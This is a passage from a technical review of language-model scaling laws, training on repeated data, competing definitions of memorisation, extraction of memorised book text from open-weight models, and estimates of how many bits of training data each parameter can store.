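The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the formula. When extrapolated to 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about 34 times Chinchilla's compute, the additive fit to the 404 runs gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while Skaling and two estimates that assume no formula give 20 to 40. The best ratio falls as compute grows on the 404 runs, but Skaling implies that it rises on the 134 runs.

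Even the additive formula does not by itself imply a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out that the ratio stays constant only if α and β are about equal, and that when both are 0.35, it equals 20 only if B is about 2.85 times A. A better training method can change these constants. With a newer optimiser, the small models in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) did best at about 4.6 tokens per parameter.

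### Training on the same text more than once

According to Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, each year the supply of web text grows by about 3%, while the compute spent on training grows fourfold. Developers who run short of text can train on the same text again. Each full pass through the text is called an epoch, and the laws above don't cover training for more than one.

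Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, for as many as 1,500 epochs. They kept the Chinchilla formula but replaced the number of tokens with a smaller effective number:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R / R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first epoch, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. By this formula, four epochs on the same text are worth about 3.7 epochs of fresh text, and 16 are worth about 10.5. The value never exceeds 16 fresh epochs, however many times the text is repeated. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion tokens.

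In this formula more repetition always helps, but in practice it can make a model worse. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text. With standard methods, a model with 300 million parameters overfit after too many epochs, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even when the number of epochs was tuned for each.

The remedy was stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, so a parameter stays large only if training on the text keeps moving it away from zero. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With stronger weight decay, the loss fell steadily as model size increased, towards an estimated limit of 3.43 nats per token for an infinitely large model.

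Kim and colleagues then averaged the predictions of separately trained models. Averaging three models of 300 million parameters each gave a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. They also trained one new 300-million-parameter model to imitate a group of eight, and it beat that limit too. A model of this size therefore had enough parameters to reach the lower loss, but ordinary training on the 200 million tokens had not achieved this. In this setting, the training method limited performance more than the number of parameters did.

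### Scaling laws with a penalty for repetition

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, replaced the idea of effective data with an explicit cost. Repeated tokens count in full in the data term, and the formula gains a fourth term:

P × R × N / U

The penalty doubles if the model doubles in size and halves if the amount of distinct text doubles. P is a fitted constant, and strong weight decay reduced it by about 70%. To test the law, the researchers fixed the compute and the data, at 500 million distinct tokens, and trained the configuration each formula recommended. The Chinchilla formula gave a model with 700 million parameters trained for 10 epochs, which reached a loss of 3.02 nats per token. Muennighoff's gave 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, with a loss of 2.96. A more flexible version of the new law gave 2.2 billion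 parameters and 3 epochs, with a loss of 2.88.

Other researchers have confirmed the need for a penalty but not its exact form. The penalty in that more flexible version grows faster than the number of repeats, with an exponent of 1.84 in the original fit. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) reports that removing the penalty made predictions 1.8 to 3.4 times worse, but that the exponent of 1.84 did not carry over to other runs. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found a penalty almost proportional to the number of repeats, with an exponent of 1.07.

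Chai and Xiong measured the value of repeated text by finding how much fresh text would have given a model of the same size the same loss. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. In models that had processed up to 20 tokens per parameter, including repeats, the value of the average repeated token fell to half that of a fresh one after four or five epochs. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten epochs.

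Their results also explain why studies disagreed about whether larger models tolerate less repetition. On a fixed collection of text, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the text grew in proportion to the model, the best number barely changed. The order of the text also mattered. With the same number of parameters, tokens and repeats, going through one portion repeatedly before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

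Chai and Xiong's fitted law predicts that, with 500 million distinct tokens, loss is lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, and that more compute than this makes the model worse. Kim and colleagues, however, kept getting better results from far larger models trained on less text. The most likely reason for the difference is that Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout, while Kim and colleagues adjusted weight decay for each model size. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Lovelace's law, which also assumes fixed settings.

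Neither Kaplan's measure of overfitting nor the penalty for repetition shows how many passages a model can reproduce. A second epoch incurs almost no repetition penalty, yet it gives the model another chance to store each passage.

### Tokens per parameter in practice

Developers who followed Kaplan's advice trained their models on very little text for their size, as the ratios in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) show. More recent developers have used far more text per parameter than Chinchilla had. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the amount of training data for several openly available models released in 2024.

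| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 250 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the ratio of training tokens to parameters in models with downloadable weights had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models had reached about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio, or roughly 400 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI counts only active parameters, because many new models use a fraction of their parameters for each token. This choice can greatly change the ratio. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes a model with 10.2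 billion parameters, of which 1.18 billion are active, trained on 1.02 trillion tokens. That is 100 tokens per parameter, or 860 per active parameter. The token count is about a twelfth of the median for comparable models that disclose theirs.

Developers exceed the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters because it minimises only training compute. A company trains a model once but may run it billions of times, and each run takes compute roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 20% more compute to train than Chinchilla did, but about a ninth as much to run. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.02 nats per token for this model, against 1.97 for Chinchilla. These predictions are rough, because most of the training runs used to fit the formula had far fewer tokens per parameter.

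Training a model on many more tokens per parameter also leaves it much less capacity for each token. Llama 3 8B was trained on more than 90 times as many tokens per parameter as Chinchilla.

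## What counts as memorisation

Whether a model with less capacity per token also memorises less of its training text depends on the definition of memorising. Researchers use three main definitions. A passage is extractable if the model reproduces it word for word from a prompt. Counterfactual memorisation is how much better a model predicts a passage because that passage was in its training data. Unintended memorisation is the information a model holds about a passage beyond what general knowledge of such text would supply. The same passage in the same model can count as memorised under one definition but not another.

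### Extractable memorisation

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls a string extractable with k tokens of context if it follows some k-token passage in the training data and the model outputs exactly that string when prompted with the passage. The model must use greedy decoding, which means outputting its most probable token at every step. For example, if a training page contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable with four words of context.

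Greedy decoding gives a yes-or-no answer and can miss much memorised text. If a model gives the right number a probability of 40% and a wrong one 45%, the test finds nothing, although a user who sampled answers from the model would see the right number 40% of the time. Some later studies therefore multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in a continuation to get the probability of the whole. Fifty tokens with a probability of 90% each have a combined probability of only 0.5%. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, count a 50-token continuation as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, which takes an average of about 87% per token. They checked this threshold on a novel published after the training data for Meta's Llama 3.1 models ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations,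 every continuation was more than a trillion times less likely than the threshold.

### Counterfactual memorisation

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the memorisation of a document x as a difference between two averages:

mem(x) = accuracy on x of models trained with x − accuracy on x of models trained without x

Accuracy is the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction is correct. To measure how much training on a document changes accuracy, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each of three datasets. They needed more than a single pair of models because two training runs differ by chance even on the same data. Each model had about 112 million parameters and was trained on a random quarter of 2.1 million documents, so about 100 models were trained on any given document and 300 were not.

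A news bulletin in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens than models that were not. A notice about stock options, one of many written from the same template, scored 0.04. The hardest documents, many badly formatted or in foreign languages, also scored low, because even the models trained on them could not learn them well. The method takes too much compute for large models, since it requires hundreds of training runs.

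### Unintended memorisation

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorisation in bits:

mem_U(x) = H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂)

Here θ̂ is the trained model and θ is a reference model, which represents general knowledge of the kind of text x is. H is the length in bits of the shortest description of x for someone who already has the models listed after the bar. The formula therefore gives the number of bits that the trained model saves beyond those the reference model already saves.

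No program can find the shortest description of every text, so Morris and colleagues estimate it from the length of an arithmetic code. With the reference model alone, the code takes −log₂ p(x | θ) bits. With both models, it takes the number of bits given by whichever model finds x more probable. The estimate is then

mem_U(x) ≈ log₂ [ max( p(x | θ̂), p(x | θ) ) / p(x | θ) ]

Unintended memorisation is zero if the trained model predicts x no better than the reference model does. Suppose x is a seven-digit phone number. A reference model that assigns every such number the same probability gives x one chance in ten million, or 23.3 bits. If the trained model gives x a probability of one half, or 1 bit, the unintended memorisation is about 22 bits. If the trained model gives x only one chance in a thousand, it is still about 13 bits, although greedy decoding would probably produce a different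 number.

Because the unit is bits, the amounts for separate examples can be added. For independent examples, the sum is a lower bound on what the model has memorised about the whole dataset. The total memorised cannot exceed the information in the model. Neither of the other definitions gives a quantity to compare with a model's capacity.

### Memorisation without overfitting

By any of the three definitions, a model can memorise a passage without overfitting, which concerns only the average loss on unseen text.

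In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters on WikiText-103, a dataset of about 103 million tokens. They took overfitting to begin with the first pass through the data after which the loss on held-out text rose. Larger models had generally memorised a larger share of the training tokens by that point.

Their measure of memorisation is loose, however, because it counts a training token as memorised whenever the model's top prediction is correct, even if the token is easy to guess. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, models correctly predicted 28% to 50% of tokens in documents that were not in their training data. A larger model predicts new text better, so it would score higher on this measure even if it stored nothing more about the training set.

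The same problem affects Tirumala and colleagues' findings on forgetting. They trained each model once on a batch of held-out text, then returned to the usual data. The share of the batch that the model predicted correctly fell and then levelled off, at a higher level for larger models. They concluded that larger models forget less, but the models must have been able to predict some of those tokens without training on the batch. In some runs, the loss on the batch kept rising after the share of correct predictions had levelled off, so loss can change while recall stays the same.

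### Four hard cases

The table shows whether each definition counts a text as memorised. The verdicts in brackets assume the aim is to find out whether the model has stored that particular text rather than a rule that generates it.

| Case | Extractable | Counterfactual | Unintended |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer to 2¹⁰⁰, from a model that can calculate it | Yes (wrong) | No (right) | No, if the reference model can calculate it too (right) |
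| One word repeated a thousand times | Yes (wrong) | No (right) | No (right) |
| A famous quotation found on thousands of pages | Yes (right) | No (wrong) | No, if the reference model knows the quotation (wrong) |
| A phone number seen once and recalled | Yes (right) | Yes, but with a low score in a long document | Yes, unless the reference model recalls it too |

Suppose a training page asks for 2¹⁰⁰, a sum taken from Morris and colleagues, and gives the 31-digit answer. A model that can do arithmetic would produce the answer without having seen the page, but the answer still counts as extractable. Its counterfactual score is near zero, because models trained without the page would also get it right. Unintended memorisation is zero bits if the reference model can calculate the answer, and about 103 bits if it guesses each digit at random. A result of zero does not prove that the trained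 model calculated the answer, since it and the reference model may both have learned it from other pages.

A repeated word causes a similar error. A model prompted with "cat" fifty times will continue with "cat", whether or not it remembers a page that does the same. Carlini and colleagues found this problem in T5, a family of models that fill in gaps in text. Sequences that occurred 138 to 158 times in the training data appeared to be better memorised than those that occurred 159 to 196 times, because the less frequent group was mostly blank space. *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), describes a definition that counts a text as memorised if a much shorter prompt can elicit it. This definition can make the same error, since it would count the output of "repeat cat 1000 times" as memorised.

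The counterfactual definition goes wrong with famous quotations, because leaving one page out of the training data makes almost no difference if thousands of others contain the same words. Zhang and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to separate rare details from common knowledge. Among documents with near-copies in their news dataset, those with more copies tended to have lower memorisation scores, with a correlation of −0.39. Researchers would have to leave out every copy at once to detect a memorised quotation this way.

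Extraction shows that a model can reproduce a passage, but not which source the model learned it from. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, on a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. The model completed a few passages, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. The book quotes both, but they also appear on many websites.

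All three definitions count the phone number as memorised if the model clearly recalls it, but each can miss it. Extraction fails if the prompt is too short or if another number is slightly more probable. The counterfactual score averages over the whole document, so a number that takes up seven of a document's 1,000 tokens can add at most 0.007. The estimate in bits gives the number its full weight, unless the reference model has memorised it too.

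### The choice of reference model

For random strings, the reference can be the true distribution, because the experimenter chose it. No one knows the true distribution of text, so Morris and colleagues used two models as references. One was the same size as the trained model but was trained on their whole dataset. The other was the model with the lowest loss on the test text, which could be much larger.

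If the reference model is too weak, ordinary skill counts as memorisation. A model trained on legal contracts would seem to have memorised a contract if the reference model had been trained only on news, even if it had only learned how contracts are usually worded. If the reference model has memorised the same text, the trained model's memorisation is not counted, which can happen when the reference model's training data include the trained model's data. A figure in bits therefore means little without a description of the reference model. Morris and colleagues point out that the counterfactual definition is close to a special case in which the reference is a model trained without the passage.

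### Common phrases in extractable text

In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) tested how much extractable text is only common text, without retraining large models. They compared the probability of a continuation after its own training prompt with its average probability after 5,000 randomly chosen training passages. A continuation that is likely after many prompts, such as "United States of America", does not show that the model remembers one particular page.

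In the largest OPT and Llama models they tested, 55% to 90% of extractable sequences failed this test. About 40% failed even in a collection of sequences that each occur only once in The Pile. On 50 passages for which the researchers did retrain a small model, their score correlated with counterfactual memorisation at 0.71.

These percentages probably do not apply to long exact copies. The 90% comes from names only four tokens long, and for 50-token continuations the researchers accepted probabilities as low as 0.01%, a tenth of the threshold that Cooper and colleagues use. The test would probably still count the answer to 2¹⁰⁰ and the repeated word as memorised, because both are likely after their own prompts and unlikely after random ones.

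Larger models had more extractable sequences, and a larger number passed the test, but the share that passed generally fell. Some of the extra text that larger models can reproduce therefore comes from better prediction of common phrases, so extraction rates alone overstate how much memorisation grows with model size.

### Model size, repetition and prompt length

In the best-known measurements of extraction, from 2022, Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on The Pile. The models have 125 million to 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A random sample would have contained very few heavily repeated passages, so they drew equal numbers from each band of length and repetition, for a total of about 500,000 sequences. The models had to produce the last 50 tokens of each sequence from the tokens before them.

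Making the model ten times as large raised the share of extractable sequences by 19 percentage points. To check how many of the sequences were simply easy to complete, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on different web pages. GPT-2 completed about 6%, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. The extractable share also rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies of a sequence in the training data. For the largest model, it rose from 33% with a prompt of 50 tokens to 65% with 450. Any such figure is therefore a lower bound, since a longer prompt might reveal more. *Shared Path* (2025) reports broadly the same effects of size and prompt length in multilingual models, although the largest mT5 model it tested recalled less than a smaller one.

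The percentages are high because the sample contained far more repeated text than The Pile as a whole. In a random sample of 1,000-token sequences, the largest model completed 7%, the smallest 4% and the largest GPT-2 model 2%. The largest model's rate was less than double the smallest's, though it has 48 times as many parameters. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the largest GPT-Neo model could reproduce at least 1% of The Pile that GPT-2 could not.

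The training data mattered at least as much as size in some comparisons. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters reproduced a smaller share of The Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. OPT's developers had removed duplicates from their data, but they had also dropped parts of The Pile and added other sources, so it is unclear which change was responsible. In a separate test that isolated the effect of duplicates, a model trained on the original data reproduced 3.6% of the sequences with fewer than 35 copies in that data, and a model trained after the removal of repeated 50-token strings reproduced 1.2% of them.

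Larger models also memorise data after seeing it fewer times. Tirumala and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer passes through WikiText-103 to predict 90% of its tokens, but this might only mean that they were better at language. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, ruled out that explanation by using 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits, which contain no patterns to learn. Larger models still memorised them sooner. When the researchers replaced all the sequences with new random ones, the models learned the second set faster than the first. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new sequences after seeing them once. Training had made the models better at memorising in general, so the speed of memorisation depends on what a model has already learned as well as on its size.

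### Frequency relative to the size of the corpus

In ordinary training data, the passages that occur most often also differ from the others in content, which makes the effect of repetition hard to isolate. To avoid this problem, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, added book passages, biographies, chats and test questions to the training data, choosing at random whether each text would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

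Models memorised the texts less well when the same number of copies appeared in a corpus five times as large. The 8-billion-parameter model memorised more than the 1-billion-parameter model at each level of repetition, and its memorisation became measurable with fewer copies. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. Two corpus sizes show the direction of this effect, but not whether making the corpus five times as large exactly cancels the effect of five times as many copies.

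Timing mattered too, so the number of copies is not enough to predict what a model will reproduce. The finished 1-billion-parameter model had not retained insertions that appeared only in the first quarter of training. It retained more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread over the whole run.

Whether a passage counted as memorised also depended on the test. For news-related Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, four copies clearly lowered the loss, but word-for-word recall became detectable only at 16. Some models were trained on several paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. At high levels of repetition, the larger of these was better at supplying personal details from a name alone than the model trained on exact copies. A model can thus retain facts about a person without retaining the wording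 of any page, and a test of exact recall would miss those facts.

### Books in open-weight models

Average rates can hide nearly complete recall of particular works. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that several of these models were trained on. At every tenth character of each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with the book's next 50. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within at least one extracted continuation.

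Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of randomly chosen sequences from Books3, and its coverage of most of the tested books was below 2%. But its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%, and still 43% when the threshold was 50% instead of 0.1%. The researchers also obtained a nearly exact copy of the whole book by starting from its first few words. Coverage of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers suing Meta, was below 0.4% in every model at thresholds of 1% and above.

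Coverage of *The Alchemist* differed greatly among models of similar size, from 49% in Llama 3.1 70B to 6% in Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% in DeepSeek V1 67B. The developers of Qwen and DeepSeek have not said whether they used Books3, so the gap could come from the choice of books, the number of copies or other training decisions. Prompt length also mattered for books. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

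Exact matching misses copies with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measured how likely Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters were to produce a passage with up to five edits. In one case, the probability of an exact copy was zero, but the probability of a near-copy was 86%. Counting near-copies raised the total for *The Great Gatsby*, which the models had already memorised heavily. The models had barely memorised Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*, although the largest recalled more of it than the others.

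Researchers have also recovered long passages of books from production models, which companies offer to the public. Nguyen and colleagues cite work in which such models reproduced much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* word for word.

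## How many bits a parameter can hold

Extraction tests identify particular passages that a model has memorised, but they do not measure how much it could memorise in total. A model's capacity is the most information about its training data, in bits, that it can learn to store. Researchers measure capacity using artificial data whose information content they know exactly. Most have found that it grows in proportion to the number of parameters, with estimates from about half a bit to four bits per parameter. In October 2026, one group reported that the number of facts a model can memorise grows exponentially with its width. But their measurements also give about two bits per parameter when the parameter count includes the embedding table.

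### Random strings

Morris and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of 64 random tokens, each drawn with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a string carries 704. The tokens give no clues about one another, so a model cannot predict a string better than chance unless its parameters hold information about that particular string. For N strings of S tokens from a vocabulary of size V,

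memorised bits = N × S × log₂ V − code length under the trained model

The code length, in bits, is the sum of the model's losses on the strings. This is unintended memorisation with the true distribution as the reference model.

To find the capacity, Morris and colleagues trained the same model on larger and larger datasets. One model in their table has 6.86 million parameters and a capacity of 25.1 million bits. It can completely memorise ten thousand strings, which contain 7 million bits, bringing the code length close to zero. A hundred thousand strings contain 70.4 million bits, of which the model can hold only 25.1 million, so its loss falls from 11 bits per token to about 7.1 and no further. With more strings, the total stays the same and the model memorises less of each string on average. They took the highest total across all dataset sizes as the capacity, which for this model is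 3.65 bits per parameter.

Models with 1 to 8 layers held an average of 3.51 bits of training data per parameter, with individual results from 2.86 to 3.94. The two lowest results came from a wide model with one layer and a narrow model with eight. All the models used bf16, a format that stores each parameter in 16 bits. With 32 bits per parameter (fp32), the average rose to 3.83. Doubling the storage therefore raised capacity by only 9%, and most of the extra bits held no training data.

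All these figures are lower bounds, because training does not always find the parameters that would store the most. On the largest datasets, the models memorised less than they did at the plateau. Every run had a million steps, so each string in a larger dataset came up less often. Morris and colleagues expected longer training to close the gap.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) applies the same method to adapters, small sets of new parameters trained on top of a finished model whose original parameters stay fixed. An adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, stored 2.00 bits per adapter parameter. The experiments also show why savings should be measured from 704 bits. Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained on ordinary language, initially needed 1,068 bits to encode a random string. Training an adapter on random strings reduced this to about 840 bits even for strings outside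 the training set, because the adapter had learned the general pattern of random tokens. Measuring from 1,068 bits would count that improvement as memorisation. The study counts only savings below 704 bits, which leaves out strings that an adapter has partly learned but that still take more than 704 bits to encode. For this reason, and because training was short, 2.00 is also a lower bound.

### Facts about invented people and real companies

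Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store when the facts appear in English sentences. They generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work, with 50 sentence templates for each detail. Because they chose the details at random from fixed lists, they could calculate that each person's details contain 47.6 bits. The place of work adds no bits, since the employer determines it. In a dataset of a million people, each name adds about 7 bits.

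Most of the words in these biographies carry no facts, so the average loss over all words would be misleading, as Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) explain in the conference version of *Physics of Language Models*. They counted only the loss on names and personal details. If a model needs 7.6 bits to encode a person's details instead of 47.6, it has stored 40 bits about that person.

Models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, across a wide range of sizes, shapes and datasets. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. An exposure is one encounter with a fact in any wording, so one pass through a large text collection can include many exposures to a common fact. The models could also answer questions using the facts they had stored, so they had not just memorised sentences. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion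 bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain.

Rounding the parameters of trained models to 8 bits (int8) caused no loss of stored knowledge. Rounding them to 4 bits lowered capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. An int8 parameter can hold at most 8 bits, so the int8 models stored a quarter of the theoretical maximum.

Low-quality data had a much larger effect. With seven junk tokens for every useful one, models stored 20 times less useful knowledge after 100 exposures, or about 0.05 bits per parameter. Even after 1,000 exposures, they stored 1.3 times less than models trained without junk had stored after 100. Allen-Zhu and Li then put a special token at the start of every useful passage, much as a web page might begin with the name of its site. This shrank the reduction at 100 exposures from 20-fold to 2-fold. Since the number of parameters and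 the junk data were unchanged, limited capacity cannot explain all of the original reduction. Much of it arose because training did not favour the useful passages when they were unmarked.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, counted facts instead of bits. The facts, such as a company's founding date or legal representative, came from a table of 10 million real companies. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts for which it could give at least 95% of the answers exactly. With a fixed number of passes through the data, capacity was proportional to the number of non-embedding parameters. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million parameters correctly predicted the capacity of one with 308 million.

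Capacity rose quickly with more passes at first, then more slowly, and levelled off at about 1,000 passes. With fewer than about 35 passes, models could memorise almost nothing to the 95% standard. Lu and colleagues also ran the experiment on Wikidata, a public database with about 15 billion facts. They estimated that a model would need about a trillion non-embedding parameters to memorise it all in 100 passes, or roughly 67 parameters per fact.

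Models also used capacity inefficiently. Anyone who knows every company's registration number can work out which company has a given number, so the reversed facts add no information. Yet learning the same facts in both directions was about as hard for a model as learning one set forwards and an unrelated set backwards. Models did save capacity on closely related details of one company, such as its type and the code for that type.

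### Why the estimates differ

Two studies from 2026 found lower capacities. Nguyen and colleagues trained transformers on random strings of 100 bits and estimated about 0.5 bits per parameter for one-layer models and 1 bit for twelve-layer models. Song and Ye, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found 0.785 bits per parameter. They were studying grokking, in which a model learns to generalise long after it has fitted its training data, and needed to know how much their models could memorise.

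| Material | What counts as stored | Exposures | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings of 64 tokens | Any saving in code length | About 20,000 for a dataset of 100,000 strings | 3.51 in bf16, 3.83 in fp32 |
| Biographies of invented people | Savings on names and personal details | 1,000 | 2 |
| Biographies of invented people | Savings on names and personal details | 100 | 1 |
| Random strings of 100 bits | 100 bits for each string predicted with 90% accuracy | From about 40 to 4 million | 0.5 to 1 |
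| Random labels for four-token inputs | Savings on the label only | Up to 5,000 | 0.785 |

The number of exposures probably explains much of Nguyen and colleagues' low figure. They showed some strings far more often than others to imitate natural language, where a few words are very common and most are rare. In their runs with twelve-layer models, the most common string appeared about 4 million times and the rarest only about 40. Allen-Zhu and Li found that even 100 exposures were too few to reach full capacity.

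The 90% threshold for memorisation can overstate or understate how much a model has stored. A string counts as a full 100 bits once the model predicts 90% of its bits correctly, although that accuracy requires only about 53 bits of information. A string predicted with 85% accuracy counts as zero bits.

The models in Song and Ye's capacity test had only about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters. For each input of four random tokens, the model had to learn one random label, worth 6.8 bits. To do so, it had to tell the inputs apart, but the test did not count information about the inputs. Song and Ye also used 20% dropout and strong weight decay, which discouraged storage. They trained in 32-bit precision, so low precision cannot have caused their result.

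The amount of training can also affect some designs more than others. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-2 models stored 1.3 times as much as Llama and Mistral models after 100 exposures, but the gap nearly disappeared after 1,000. They traced the gap to a component of the newer designs that is harder to train. Researchers have tested the effects of exposures and precision separately, but nobody has done so for all the differences between these studies, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the range from 0.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

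Applying these figures to large commercial models takes further assumptions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter to estimate undisclosed model sizes from the models' factual knowledge. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the space for random facts in a real model is orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter count, because training methods discourage pure memorisation and more structured knowledge takes up much of the capacity. This argument is theoretical, but Allen-Zhu and Li's results with junk data are consistent with it.

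Tests of released models show that size affects factual recall, but they don't measure capacity in bits. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) compares 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The quality of factual recall rose by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in size, and size accounted for about 79% of the variation. Llama models did better than their size predicted, and Gemma and Qwen models did worse. An estimate of a model's size based on its knowledge would therefore also depend on how its developers trained it.

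### Exponential growth with width

In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies underestimated capacity because they trained their models too briefly and tuned them too little. For their own experiments, Basareh and colleagues used random facts of the form "subject, relation, object", with three relations and one token for each subject, relation and object. For each dataset, they searched for the narrowest one-layer model that could learn every fact. They allowed up to 40,000 passes through the data and used an automated search to tune the learning rate, weight decay and other settings.

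The smallest width d that could hold N facts was close to

d = 2.756 × ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

According to this formula, doubling a large dataset adds only about 1.9 to the width. The non-embedding part of the model has 12d² + 15d parameters, so its size grows far more slowly than the number of facts. Over a range from 45 to 49,920 facts, a statistical test rejected a straight line and a power law but not this formula.

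The embedding table has a row for every entity, however, and larger datasets contained more entities. Basareh and colleagues also calculated capacity with the table included:

| Facts | Smallest width | Embedding table's share of parameters | Bits per non-embedding parameter | Bits per parameter, including embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 25% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 68% | 5.7 | 1.80 |
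| 6,240 | 14.3 | 92% | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 99% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

The largest model had 4,617 non-embedding parameters, which could hold at most 148,000 bits at 32 bits each. The facts contain 700,000 bits, so most of the information must be in the embedding table. The figure of 151.6 bits per parameter comes from dividing all 700,000 bits by the non-embedding parameters alone, so it cannot measure what each of them holds. With the table included, capacity levels off at about 2.2 bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's result.

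A fixed capacity per parameter would also explain why Basareh and colleagues observed the width growing logarithmically with the number of entities. Each entity is the subject of three facts. With 16,640 possible entities, each answer carries 14 bits, so the model must store 42 bits per entity. An entity's row in the table contains 19 numbers, so each number holds about 2.2 bits. Doubling the number of entities doubles the number of rows but adds only one bit to each answer, so each row needs room for three more bits.

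*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proved that a model can store facts this way. In its construction, each subject's row in the embedding table contains a separate block for each relation, and the rest of the network picks out the block for the relation in the question. For N subjects and R relations, a width of 6R log N + 1 is enough. Ravfogel and colleagues note that the total number of parameters is similar to that of other constructions, because the facts have moved into the embedding table.

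To separate the effect of the number of facts from that of vocabulary size, Basareh and colleagues ran another experiment that kept the number of facts at 9,216 and varied the number of entities and relations. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 was enough. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the model needed a width of 45, so the number of facts alone does not determine the width. Capacity per parameter changed much less. The first model stores 121,400 bits of facts in about 55,800 parameters, or 2.2 bits per parameter, and the second stores 60,700 bits in about 33,600, or 1.8. The embedding table contains only about a quarter of the second model's parameters, so the rest of the network must be storing facts too.

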